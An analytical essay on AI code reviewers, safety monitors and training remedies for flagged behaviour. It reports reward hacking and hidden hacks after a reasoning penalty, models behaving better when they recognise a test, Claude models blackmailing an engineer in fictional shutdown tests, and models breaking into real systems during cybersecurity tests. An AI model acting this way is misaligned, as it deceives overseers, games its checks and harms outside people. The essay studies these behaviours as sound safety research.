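Engineers describe a reviewer's accuracy with two measures. *Precision* is the share of its comments that are correct, and *recall* is the share of real faults that it finds. Trębacz and colleagues deliberately gave up some recall to get higher precision. They argue that people bypass a slow or noisy check, however good it is technically. In their account, a comment is worth making when the following value is positive:

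P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose that catching a bug saves an hour, checking any comment takes five minutes, and a false alarm wastes another ten. A comment with an 80% chance of being right then saves 41 minutes on average (48 − 5 − 2). Comments break even at about a 21% chance of being right, so the reviewer should mention even a fairly doubtful bug if it could be serious. If correcting a misspelled note saves only five minutes, a comment on it breaks even when it is certain to be right and loses time on average when it is not.

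The formula scores each comment separately, but a false alarm also affects how people respond to the next comment. Suppose one reviewer makes 10 comments on a project, eight of them correct, and another makes 40, 12 of them correct. The second finds four more bugs, but the code's author has to spend an extra 150 minutes checking comments. If the false alarms lead the author to read only half of the 40, they will fix about six bugs, compared with eight from the first reviewer.

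Developers seem to ignore many automated comments. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) studied 54,713 comments that three AI reviewers made on 341 Python projects. Developers left 15,652 of them unresolved, and 93% of those got no reply. Among 470 unresolved comments that did get a reply, developers rejected 67 as incorrect and 112 because the code was deliberately written that way. They had accepted 114 of the 470 without marking them as resolved, so an unresolved comment doesn't always mean that nobody acted.

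An AI reviewer that doesn't know the project will keep objecting to deliberate choices. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 55% of the developers surveyed gave AI reviewers instructions specific to their team or repository, and 46% gave them access to other code or documentation. OpenAI also lets teams set how many doubtful comments they want to see. A team can use this setting to find more bugs or to see fewer comments, and a team under deadline pressure has a reason to choose fewer comments.

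OpenAI uses a different check when it trains the model that writes code. That check can raise far more false alarms because no person has to read them. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a single check used for both jobs could fail at each, partly because a model trained to pass it might learn to write overcautious or oddly stylised code.

### How often a comment leads to a correction

At OpenAI, authors change their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. This is a useful measure of repair but not of the reviewer's precision, because the other 47.3% include not only false alarms but also correct comments that weren't worth acting on and comments about real bugs that the author left in.

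The reviewer comments on 36% of the pull requests that Codex writes entirely by itself in its cloud service. Authors change the code after 46% of those comments, compared with 53% for comments on human-written code. If each flagged pull request received one comment, 1,000 pull requests from Codex would lead to 360 comments and about 166 corrections. Possible explanations for the lower rate on Codex's code include that the reviewer may be less accurate on it, or that people may be less willing to revise code they didn't write.

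More worryingly, the writer and the reviewer may share blind spots, since both are the same model. When Trębacz and colleagues gave the reviewer less time to think, its ability to find known bugs fell faster on model-written code than on human-written code. They conclude that the reviewer is still similarly effective on both, but acknowledge that they have no clean way to measure this. The rate of corrections doesn't account for bugs that both the writer and the reviewer miss.

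Outside OpenAI, Cynthia and colleagues found that developers marked 54.8% of Codex's comments as resolved, compared with 67.2% for Cursor and 72.9% for GitHub's Copilot. Many of Copilot's resolved comments concerned documentation or alternative approaches, while nearly nine in ten of Codex's concerned functional defects, which may take more work to fix, so Copilot's higher rate doesn't necessarily make it the better reviewer. The strongest predictor of resolution was a suggested edit that the developer could apply directly.

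Marking a review comment as resolved doesn't prove that anyone fixed the fault. Alenezi (2026), in *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution*, gives the example of a function that should reject every quantity of zero or less. The first fix rejects negative numbers but still accepts zero. A later fix handles both, and then a change to another part of the program lets zero through again. In Alenezi's experiments on artificial code histories, a check that stopped after its first success missed every fault that came back. Rerunning the relevant tests whenever the code they depended on changed caught about 80% of them.

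### What correcting AI code costs people

Even when AI output is mostly good, someone has to find the bad part and fix it. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, measured this effort in a randomised trial for METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI. Sixteen developers completed 246 real tasks on large projects they knew well, and were randomly allowed or forbidden to use AI on each task. Most used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

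The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's proposed changes. When they rejected one, they sometimes tried another prompt and sometimes reverted the change and gave up on it. One developer spent at least an hour on an AI solution before throwing it away. Every developer reported having to modify the code they accepted, 56% said they often made major changes, and 75% read every line.

On tasks where they could use AI, the developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. These tasks took 19% longer than they would have without AI, so a 100-minute task took 119 minutes, including about 11 for reviewing and cleaning up. The AI also saved some time on writing code and looking things up, so cleanup can't explain the slowdown by itself, but Becker and colleagues list the AI's low reliability among five likely causes. Afterwards, the developers estimated that AI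 had made them 20% faster.

Newer tools have made the 19% figure out of date. METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. The returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and the new ones took an estimated 4% less. Neither estimate rules out a small slowdown. But both probably understate the benefit, because many developers refused to take part or held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year earlier.

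The 44% and 9% figures come from the same early-2025 tools, so they are a poor guide to how much cleanup the work of today's agents needs. METR's second experiment measured how long whole tasks took, but even that became harder to measure because some developers now do other work while an agent runs. The gap between developers' perceived and actual speed is still a good reason to distrust their estimates of the time AI saves them.

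Some of the work may also have moved from the person who uses the AI to the people who check the result. *Vibe Coding* (2026) cites data from Faros AI on 22,000 developers. By May 2026, individual developers were still producing more, but review time for pull requests, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request had all grown several times faster than their output. These are one company's observations and don't prove that AI caused the increases.

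Overloaded reviewers may look less closely. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public repositories for AI research and found that human review generally declined as signs of automation increased. Reviewers also wrote fewer comments per thousand lines of code, whether or not AI had written it. An automated reviewer can make up for some of this, but Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams may start treating a clean automated review as a guarantee.

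### What each kind of edit leaves behind

Safe-completion training changes the model's weights, so it affects every later user, including those whose product has no monitor. OpenAI runs its system-card content tests without the external safeguards, so the scores reflect the model alone. However, the model may still contain the information it leaves out of its answers, and a successful jailbreak can extract it.

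Mistakes in the training spread just as widely. If the safety grader is too strict about one branch of chemistry, every chemist who uses the model gets vaguer answers, and some may not realise anything is missing. A mistaken review comment affects one pull request, and the author can reject it.

Code review corrects the file but doesn't change the model, which can make the same error in another repository. In the *Level Up!* survey, 25% of developers added human feedback from earlier reviews to the AI reviewer's instructions or context. This makes the reviewer more accurate on that project, but it doesn't make the model that writes the code less likely to repeat its mistakes.

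Codex's pull requests draw a comment 36% of the time, which is a raw flag rate. A new version of Codex usually comes with a new reviewer, so a lower rate wouldn't by itself show that the model writes better code. OpenAI could find out by running the old reviewer on the new model's code and by counting the bugs people find after release.

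## Training on flagged behaviour, or leaving it out of training

A developer who wants to change the model itself can use a monitor during training. They can *penalise* flagged attempts, so that the model learns to avoid them, or *filter* them out, so that the model learns nothing from them. Filtering discards the flagged work, while penalising, like safe-completion training, is an attempt at repair.

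Most of the experiments in this section concern *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a high score in training without doing the task as intended. Suppose a developer rewards a model for writing programs that pass ten tests. The model can write a program that works, or one that recognises the ten test inputs and prints the expected answers. Both pass all ten tests, so training can make the model more likely to cheat.

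In *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), the interpretability company Goodfire reports finding reward hacking in 50–96% of runs when it examined three leading open models on three tests of agents. It counted broadly, including cases where a model copied a solution from memory after being told to solve the problem itself. Hu, Ward and colleagues write in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (2026) that a habit of reward hacking may spread to worse behaviour, such as deception and sabotage of research.

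### Penalising flagged attempts

A developer can build a penalty into the reward like this:

reward = task score − penalty × flag

The flag is 1 if the monitor flags the attempt and 0 otherwise. Suppose the penalty is 1 and honest programs pass the tests 40% of the time. An honest attempt then gets an average reward of 0.4, a flagged hack gets 0, and a hack the monitor misses gets 1. Training strengthens whatever gets more than the average reward, so it strengthens missed hacks the most, however rare they are at first.

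In a hypothetical run, the model cheats on 100 of its first 1,000 attempts, and the monitor catches 99 of those. After training that penalises flagged attempts, the model cheats on 35 attempts in 1,000, and the monitor catches five. Flags have fallen by 95% but cheating by only 65%, and the monitor now misses 30 cases instead of one. The penalty has reduced the model's tendency to cheat, but it has also made some of the remaining cheating harder to detect.

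Hu and colleagues warn that this can happen when developers feed a monitor's verdicts into the reward, citing *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, a March 2025 paper by Baker and colleagues. A monitor that works well early in training may miss nearly all misbehaviour by the end.

Google found an example in one of its own training runs. Its developers had accidentally let a penalty for shortcuts act on the model's written reasoning, the working that it produces before an answer. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the results in a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*:

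| Measure | Change over the training run |
|---|---|
| Hacking-related terms in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Features of solutions associated with reward hacking | Up 26% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the model was improving. If the number of hacks rose in proportion to the features associated with them, every 100 hacks at the start became 126 by the end. Silent hacks would then have risen from about 11 to 46, and openly mentioned ones would have fallen from 89 to 80. That is a fall of only about 10%, while hacking-related terms fell by 61%, perhaps because the model still mentioned many shortcuts but in fewer words.

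In a comparable run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before, so the penalty is the likely reason it stopped mentioning them in the other run. The comparison doesn't show that the penalty caused more cheating, since hacks may have kept earning reward in both runs and could have become more common anyway. The run was also small, and no production model came from it. Cheng notes that Gemini models have generally had more control over their written reasoning than OpenAI's, so the same mistake might have a smaller effect elsewhere.

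*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), a Google post, cites this run as a reason for not penalising what the company's models write in their reasoning. The policy keeps the reasoning useful as evidence. Penalising the shortcuts themselves would at least target the right behaviour, but it would still favour any shortcut the monitor missed.

### Dropping flagged attempts

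When flagged attempts are filtered out of training, hacks that the monitor misses still earn full reward and teach the model to cheat. Filtering looks safer than penalising because the model loses nothing when the monitor flags an attempt. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Cloud, 2026), the paper on the work that Hu and colleagues summarise, tested both responses with monitors that made systematic errors. Neither stopped the models from learning to hack.

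A filter that misses a few examples of cheating can leave enough for a model to learn to cheat. *Countdown-Code* (2026) uses arithmetic puzzles that a model can either solve or pass by tampering with the program that checks its answer. The researchers can verify the arithmetic separately, so they know exactly when a model has cheated. They found that models could learn to cheat when as little as 1% of the examples they were trained to imitate contained cheating. If 500 of 10,000 examples contain cheating and a filter removes 80% of those, 100 remain among 9,600 examples, which is just over 1%.

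Even a perfect filter may not be enough. In *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels*, Azarbal and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, coding problems along with the tests its program had to pass. One test in each problem was wrong, so a correct program would fail it. To pass every test, the model had to write a special case for the wrong one.

The researchers told the model to pass the tests even if it had to cheat, and it cheated 28% of the time. To discard the cheating, they sampled ten answers for each problem, selected clean ones, and used another model to remove any remaining hacks. They also inspected the results by hand and found two or three hacks that the other model had missed. This left 146 examples, all with programs free of hacks.

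Next they trained one copy of GPT-4o-mini on these examples with the original instruction to cheat before each honest program, and it cheated less afterwards. They trained another copy on the same honest programs without the instruction, and it cheated significantly more on new problems of the same kind than it had before training.

### How a clean answer can carry the tendency

The filter checked the programs but not the reasoning that came before them, which was also in the examples. The reasoning mentioned the tests in half of the examples, stated an intention to pass them in 32%, and identified a test as wrong in 20%. In one example, the model was writing a function to find the smallest of three numbers. It noticed that a test expected the wrong answer and considered adding a special case to pass it, but then wrote the correct function.

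When a developer trains a model to imitate an example, the training makes every part of that example more likely, including the reasoning. With the instruction to cheat removed, the model learns to think about the tests when nobody has asked it to. Its chance of cheating is

P(cheat) = P(T) × P(cheat | T) + P(not T) × P(cheat | not T)

where T means that the reasoning focuses on the tests. Training on honest programs lowers both chances of cheating on the right, but it can raise P(T) by enough to outweigh them. The table shows this with invented numbers.

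| Model | Reasoning focuses on tests | Cheats after such reasoning | Cheats otherwise | Cheats overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training: seldom thinks about tests | 10% | 40% | 2% | 5.8% |
| Before training: usually thinks about tests | 90% | 40% | 2% | 36.2% |
| Either model after training on the clean examples | 50% | 30% | 1% | 15.5% |

The same examples make the first model worse and the second one better. Azarbal and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained other OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's clean answers. Without the instruction, the examples increased cheating in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had cheated a lot before the training. Every model cheated more after training without the instruction than after training with it.

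The effect also appeared in tests on other models, which shows that *subliminal learning* can't explain all of it. In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from another model's output even though nothing in the visible content seems to express it, and this works best between models that share the same origin. Subliminal learning may still have contributed in GPT-4o-mini, where the effect was largest.

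Several readers suggested training on the programs alone, without the reasoning, and Azarbal agreed that this test would be valuable. If the cheating disappeared, that would show fairly clearly that the reasoning was responsible. Another reader questioned the claim that training on clean answers without the instruction to cheat produced nearly as much cheating as ordinary training on only hacks. The ordinary training kept that instruction in place, so the model could have learned to cheat only when told to.

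Azarbal and colleagues say that their procedure is almost certainly not why today's leading models hack, since developers don't usually ask for cheating and then hide the request. They confirmed the effect only in this coding task and a multiple-choice version of it. But the experiment shows that a training example can be flawed even when its outcome is clean. A developer who drops every session in which an agent deleted a shared branch may keep many others in which it planned the deletion but happened not to carry it out.

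The developer could also filter the reasoning. Azarbal predicted that halving the share of examples that mention tests would reduce the effect by 40% in GPT-4o-mini and by 70% in the other models. But selecting for innocent-looking reasoning could favour a model that cheats without mentioning it, as the penalty did in Google's run.

Another option is the reverse procedure, *recontextualization*, which Azarbal later worked on. It generates answers under instructions that discourage bad behaviour, then trains the model to give the same answers under more permissive instructions that would have allowed it to misbehave.

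### Keeping the flagged attempts out of the final model

Hu and colleagues tried keeping flagged attempts in training without penalising them. Their method, GRAFT, adds a small set of new weights and lets the model learn from flagged attempts only through these. After training, the developer deletes the added weights, which ideally removes the cheating too.

| Attempt | Filtering | Penalising | GRAFT |
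|---|---|---|---|
| Honest success | Model learns from it | Model learns from it | Model learns from it |
| Hack that the monitor flags | Model learns nothing | Model learns to avoid it | Only the removable part learns from it |
| Hack that the monitor misses | Model learns to repeat it | Model learns to repeat it, and it gains ground as flagged hacks disappear | Model can learn from it, but deleting the removable part reduced such hacks too |

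The last cell is surprising because the monitor never flagged those attempts. A plausible explanation is that the removable part learns to cheat from the flagged hacks and then produces many of the unflagged ones too, so training does less to teach them to the rest of the model.

The model also gains nothing by hiding a hack, because flags don't lower its reward. In tests on models with 135 million to 8 billion parameters, deleting the added parameters reduced or stopped the hacking while the models kept most of what they had learned about the intended task. The researchers also trained Qwen3-32B, a larger open model, on leading models' work that included reward hacks, and it did not learn to hack.

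GRAFT loses less training material than filtering because it uses flagged attempts instead of discarding them. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only small models and simple monitors. In a leading model, useful skills and cheating may be too entangled for a developer to remove one without the other.

A flag can also show that the training task is faulty. Goodfire suggests using its monitor to find broken or impossible tasks, which encourage models to hack, and repairing them before training continues. In Azarbal and colleagues' experiment, for instance, fixing the incorrect test would have removed the reason to cheat. Repairing a task stops the model from learning more hacking from it, but doesn't undo what the model has already learned.

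### Training on cases like the test

Developers also train models on examples of the behaviour they want. Anthropic tried this after finding that its Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed people in fictional tests. In one test, a company is about to shut down an AI agent, and the agent discovers an engineer's affair. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compares several remedies, mainly on Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5.

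Kutasov and colleagues traced most of the problem to gaps in safety training. Almost all the safety examples for Claude 4 had been chats in which the model had no tools. That had been enough for models that people mostly chatted with, but it didn't cover agents that could send emails or change files. They think that in situations the training didn't cover, the model fell back on what it had learned from ordinary text, including science fiction about dangerous AIs. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the story gave the AI a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation.

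The researchers first wrote thousands of dilemmas similar to the tests and had the model respond. A language model judge removed every response in which the AI acted unethically, and the researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 on the rest. The table shows how often the model then misbehaved, averaged over three tests that tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

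| Training examples | Approximate size | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | None | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the tests, filtered for good choices | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with responses written under instructions to follow ethical principles | 30 million tokens | 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million tokens | 1% |

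The filtered examples had surprisingly little effect, although each showed an AI resisting a temptation similar to those in the test. For the third row, the researchers instructed the model to consider ethical principles while writing its responses, then removed those instructions before training. These responses explained why the model rejected the unethical choice, whereas the earlier ones had often ignored that choice.

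This resembles the cheating experiment in reverse. When Azarbal and colleagues removed an instruction to cheat, the model learned the suspicious reasoning it had produced. Kutasov and colleagues instead removed an instruction to be principled, and their model learned the principled reasoning. Both groups had filtered for acceptable outcomes, so the reasoning that passed the filter seems to have caused much of the effect.

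*Teaching Claude Why* reports another result that supports this. Placing an instruction to be ruthless before well-behaved responses during training reduced misbehaviour further. As in recontextualization, the model learned to behave well even when its instructions encouraged the opposite.

Training on cases like the tests reduced misbehaviour to 1% (fourth row), but it didn't improve the models' results on a separate set of automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much in general. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had this kind of training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which hadn't been trained this way. The two models differ in other ways too, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the audits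 of the experimental models.

The model may have learned to recognise one kind of story and respond well to it, without hiding anything on purpose. Either way, the test no longer gives the developer a fair sample of how the model behaves elsewhere.

### Training on reasons and unfamiliar situations

The advice examples in the last row look very different from the tests. In them, a user, not the AI, faces a dilemma, such as whether to get around a rule to achieve something worthwhile, and the AI gives careful advice. Training on these examples matched the best result of the test-like training with about 1/28 as much text, and gave the best overall score on Anthropic's broader audit. Because the model wasn't trained on test-like examples, its improvement on the tests is much better evidence of a general change than the improvement from test-like training.

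The quality of the advice was crucial. Before each answer was used for training, Claude checked it against the relevant part of its *constitution* (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and behave) and rewrote it. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, barely below the 22% of a model with no extra training.

In other experiments, the researchers trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. Training on a large set of these cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. The benefit also survived later reinforcement learning, at least in a smaller model. Developers usually do more training after fixing a problem, and that training could undo a shallow fix.

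Anthropic also made its chat-based safety training more varied by adding tools the model could see but didn't need and making the instructions more complex, while keeping the users' harmful requests the same. With these changes, misbehaviour on the agent tests fell slightly faster, which supports the view that the earlier training had covered too narrow a range of situations.

These methods target a model's character in ethical dilemmas, and Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that the methods would stop reward hacking in tasks that reward it. A model that learns good principles from advice may still learn to cheat if cheating keeps earning full reward. They tested only three kinds of scenario and ran most of their experiments on small and medium-sized Claude models.

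### When the model recognises a test

A model that behaves well in a test may do so because it has recognised the test. Let *s* be the share of test cases in which it does. The rate of misbehaviour that the developer measures is then

measured rate = s × (rate when it recognises a test) + (1 − s) × (rate when it doesn't)

Suppose a model misbehaves 5% of the time when it recognises a test and 40% of the time otherwise. If it recognises 20% of the tests, the measured rate of misbehaviour is 33%. If a later version recognises 90% of them, the measured rate falls to 8.5%, even though the model's behaviour in each situation hasn't changed. New models often recognise more tests because they are more capable, so the measured rate can fall even if nobody has improved their behaviour.

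Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, broke out of its sandbox less often than earlier Claude models, according to Pogorelec's article on the release. It was also more aware of being tested than Anthropic's other recent models, according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026).

Anthropic measured the model's awareness of being tested with tools that read its internal activations, which could detect suspicion the model hadn't written down. A judge scored each audit transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model had internally treated the situation as a test and that this had shaped one of its choices.

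| Model | Audit transcripts in which awareness of a test shaped a choice |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |

A rise in test recognition from 32% to 43% could explain only a modest improvement. If recognising a test stopped all misbehaviour and nothing else changed, the measured rate of misbehaviour would fall by about 16%, because the share of transcripts without recognition would fall from 68% to 57%. A much larger fall would need another cause, such as better training. But these percentages come from behavioural audits, and recognition may have been more or less common in the sandbox tests.

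As cheema points out, Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. A model could well misbehave more if it believes that nothing is real. In four cases that Anthropic disclosed between July and September, Claude models in an outside partner's cybersecurity tests were told that they were in a simulation without internet access. A misconfiguration had connected them to the internet, and they broke into real organisations' systems, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). For this kind of behaviour, a model that recognises a test might look worse than it would be in ordinary use.

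The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar incident with Claude Mythos 5. It gave the model internet access and a hacking challenge on a simulated network, with Anthropic's usual cybersecurity safeguards switched off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the challenge in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

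Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and the institute disagree about why. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes the two explanations as improved training and awareness of being evaluated. Either could account for the lower rate of misbehaviour, but evaluators could help distinguish them by repeating the same challenge with stronger and weaker signs that it is a test. Improved training should help in both versions, while an improvement due to awareness should shrink when the signs are weak.

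### Evidence that a disposition is gone

Anthropic distinguishes *pervasive* misalignment, which affects a model's behaviour in general, from *context-dependent* misalignment, which appears only in some situations. A hidden disposition is usually context-dependent, because the model still misbehaves in situations the monitor or test doesn't cover. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed in its models, but lists among its limitations that context-dependent forms may be harder to find and more harmful than Anthropic expects.

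Several comparisons can help tell a removed disposition from a hidden one:

| Comparison | If training removed the disposition | If training hid it |
|---|---|---|
| A monitor that the developer didn't use in training | Finds fewer problems too | Finds as many as before, or more |
| Situations unlike the training examples | Behaviour improves there as well | Behaviour improves only near the training examples |
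| The same task with strong and weak signs of a test | The model behaves well in both versions | The model behaves worse in one of them |
| Internal signals linked to the behaviour | They fade along with the behaviour | They continue after the model stops mentioning it |
| A similar model trained on tasks that offered no way to cheat | The two models cheat about equally often | The retrained model cheats more |

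In Google's run, the developers penalised words in the model's reasoning but not features of its solutions. Google examined both, and only the words improved. The solutions would have been weaker evidence if the developers had penalised their features too, so a developer needs to keep at least one good monitor out of training.

A developer can also search for harm that has already happened. After the break-ins, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that matched. Anthropic found no other case as serious as the four it already knew about. An earlier search had missed one of those four because it covered too few transcripts. Most misbehaviour leaves less obvious traces than an internet connection, so searching transcripts works better for some dispositions than others.

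Researchers at Goodfire averaged a model's activations on simple examples of cheating code, did the same for honest code, and took the difference between the two averages. This gave them a direction in the model's internal state that accompanied reward hacking. Monitors built on such signals caught hacks that a language model reading the written reasoning had missed. If Google had had a reliable signal of this kind for its training run, it could have checked whether the signal stayed strong while the hacking-related terms disappeared.

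An internal signal isn't conclusive evidence of cheating, however. It may appear when a model considers cheating and decides against it, or when it reads about someone else who cheated. It may also weaken because the model has come to represent cheating differently. A developer who trains the model to suppress the signal can no longer use it as independent evidence, as with any other monitor.

The last comparison in the table comes from *Steering RL Training*, which judges remedies for reward hacking against a model trained in the same environment without the loophole. A successful remedy should bring cheating down to that model's level or lower without making the retrained model worse at the task, which rules out remedies that reduce cheating only by making the model less capable. This standard is stricter than comparing the model with its own earlier version, because a 60% fall in cheating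 can still leave far more than in the model trained without the loophole. Outside an experiment, the comparison is often impossible because a developer who knew about every loophole would have closed them before training.

By these standards, the advice training in *Teaching Claude Why* has the best evidence for a general change. It improved behaviour in tests very unlike its examples and on a broader audit. Claude Sonnet 4 also finished its initial training before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario, so it couldn't have known that test in advance. It could still have guessed that it was being tested, and the experiments didn't compare its behaviour with and without that suspicion.

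A disposition can also return if later training rewards it. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more or less common. A developer who has just reduced cheating could use it to check whether the remaining tasks still reward cheating. If they do, a low rate today is weak evidence that the model will still rarely cheat after another month of training.

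## Does cheap repair weaken the incentive to fix the model?

Changing a model's disposition takes research time and computing, and the attempt may fail or only hide the problem. A developer whose repair system already saves nearly all flagged work may see little reason to try. The user who asked for a tidy repository gets one whether or not the model is fixed, and the agent's readiness to delete other people's branches shows up only in a log.

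### The argument and its premises

The worry that repair leads developers to neglect the model rests on three premises:

1. Developers fix a disposition when leaving it alone costs them more than fixing it.
2. Repair lowers the visible cost of each flag.
3. Repair does not lower the harm from bad actions that the monitor misses.

If all three are true, a developer who can repair flagged work cheaply may leave a disposition in place even when its total harm far exceeds the cost of fixing it.

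In an invented example, an agent takes 10 million actions a year, and 10,000 of them are dangerous. The monitor catches 8,300 and misses 1,700. Each missed action does $2,000 of damage, of which 2% falls on the developer and the rest on other people. Each flag costs the developer $20 if the developer discards the work, mainly because customers are annoyed, and $1 if the developer repairs it. Retraining the model to remove its disposition to take dangerous actions would cost $200,000.

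| Yearly cost of leaving the disposition alone | Discard | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Handling 8,300 correct flags | $166,000 | $8,300 |
| Developer's 2% share of the damage from missed actions | $68,000 | $68,000 |
| Total cost to the developer | $234,000 | $76,300 |
| Total damage from missed actions, whoever bears it | $3,400,000 | $3,400,000 |
| Does a $200,000 fix pay for the developer? | Yes | No |

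The fix would prevent $3.4 million of damage a year in both columns, but the developer who repairs flagged work has no financial reason to pay for it.

This result depends heavily on the assumption that the developer bears 2% of the damage. If it bore 10%, it would lose $340,000 a year to missed actions and would retrain the model however cheap repairs were. A developer that bore none of the damage wouldn't retrain even if it discarded all flagged work. With these numbers, cheap repair changes the decision only when the developer bears between 1% and about 5.6% of the damage.

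### How well the premises hold

The first premise is roughly right, but developers consider more than the cost of handling flags. Anthropic put a lot of research into stopping its models from blackmailing people in fictional tests, where no customer had lost any work. Reputation probably explains part of this. In his November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. He writes that those companies then almost always become more interested in those practices. He has an obvious stake in this account, and in an earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he warns that commercial incentives can also spur "a race to the bottom."

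The first premise also depends on a fix being available. When retraining only hides a disposition, a developer may spend the $200,000 and still have most of the problem. The developer might then rely on repair because it has no better option, and making repair more expensive wouldn't create one.

Coding agents are strong evidence for the second premise, since a retry loses far less work than ending the session. But a developer that runs the monitor can still count every flag, including those users never notice. It no longer gets users' complaints about them, though, and complaints are harder to ignore than a number in a log.

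The third premise is true as long as the threshold stays fixed, because a repair system can't act on work the monitor didn't flag. But cheap repair makes it practical for a developer to lower the threshold, so that the monitor misses less.

### When it pays to flag

Let *p* be the chance that an action is harmful, *L* the loss if the harm occurs, *c* the handling cost of a flag and *h* the share of the harm that survives the repair. Letting the action through costs *pL* on average. Flagging it costs *c* plus the harm that survives, *hpL*. It therefore pays to flag the action when

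c + hpL < pL, or p > c / (L(1 − h))

Suppose a harmful action causes a loss of 2,000. If discarding costs 20 and prevents all the harm, flagging is worthwhile when the chance of harm is above 1% (20 / 2,000). If repair costs 1 and prevents half the harm, the threshold falls to 0.1% (1 / 1,000). Repair therefore justifies flagging actions with a tenth of the risk, even though it is only half as effective.

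At these costs, repair justifies the stricter monitor unless more than 95% of the harm survives. All of it survives when an agent that always proposes the same bad action gets unlimited retries. If that agent gets only three attempts and the monitor has an 83% chance of catching each one, about 31% of the harm that the monitor first caught survives.

But a stricter monitor doesn't always reduce harm. Suppose that of 100,000 actions, 200 have a 10% chance of causing harm, 2,000 have a 0.4% chance and 97,800 have a 0.002% chance. With no monitor, about 30 would cause harm.

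| Response | Actions flagged | Handling cost | Harmful actions that remain | Total cost, harm included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discard above 1% | 200 | 4,000 | 10 | 24,000 |
| Discard above 0.1% | 2,200 | 44,000 | 2 | 48,000 |
| Repair above 0.1% | 2,200 | 2,200 | 16 | 34,200 |
| Repair from 0.1% to 1.9%, discard above that | 2,200 | 6,000 | 6 | 18,000 |

A developer who switches from discarding all flagged work to repairing all of it gets a stricter monitor but more harm, because repair leaves half of the harm even in the most dangerous cases. Using both works better than using either alone. Discarding costs 19 more than repair but prevents the harm that repair would leave, so it is better when 19 < *hpL*, which here means a risk above 1.9%.

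Anthropic did something close to this with Fable 5, using easier repair to justify a stricter monitor. It set a wide safety margin, which it later narrowed, and provided a fallback for most flagged requests. The fallback now excludes attempts to extract the model's reasoning.

The rule also depends on whose losses the developer counts. If it counts only the 5% of *L* that it bears, its threshold rises from 1% to 20% for discarding and from 0.1% to 2% for repair. Cheap repair still makes the monitor much stricter, but both thresholds are 20 times higher than they should be when everyone's losses count.

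### Most of the cost of discarding comes from false flags

Developers' losses from discarding flagged work usually wouldn't fall noticeably when the model improved, so those losses wouldn't give them much reason to improve it. This weakens the case some people might make for discarding work as an incentive.

The example is again the agent that takes 10 million actions a year. The share of dangerous actions, one in 1,000, is an assumption. The catch rate of 83% and the false-positive rate of 0.4% come from Anthropic's March tests of auto mode. Anthropic measured those rates on different sets of actions, so combining them is also an assumption.

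The monitor correctly flags 8,300 of the 10,000 dangerous actions. It also wrongly flags 0.4% of the 9,990,000 harmless ones, or 39,960, so about 83% of its 48,260 flags are false. If each discard costs $20, the developer pays about $965,000 a year. Eliminating the model's dangerous actions would save only $166,000 of that, while halving the monitor's false positives would save about $400,000.

The result changes a lot with the assumed share of dangerous actions:

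| Dangerous actions | Correct flags a year | False flags a year | Share of flags that are false | Fall in flags if training halves the dangerous actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 83,000 | 39,600 | 32% | 34% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8,300 | 39,960 | 83% | 9% |
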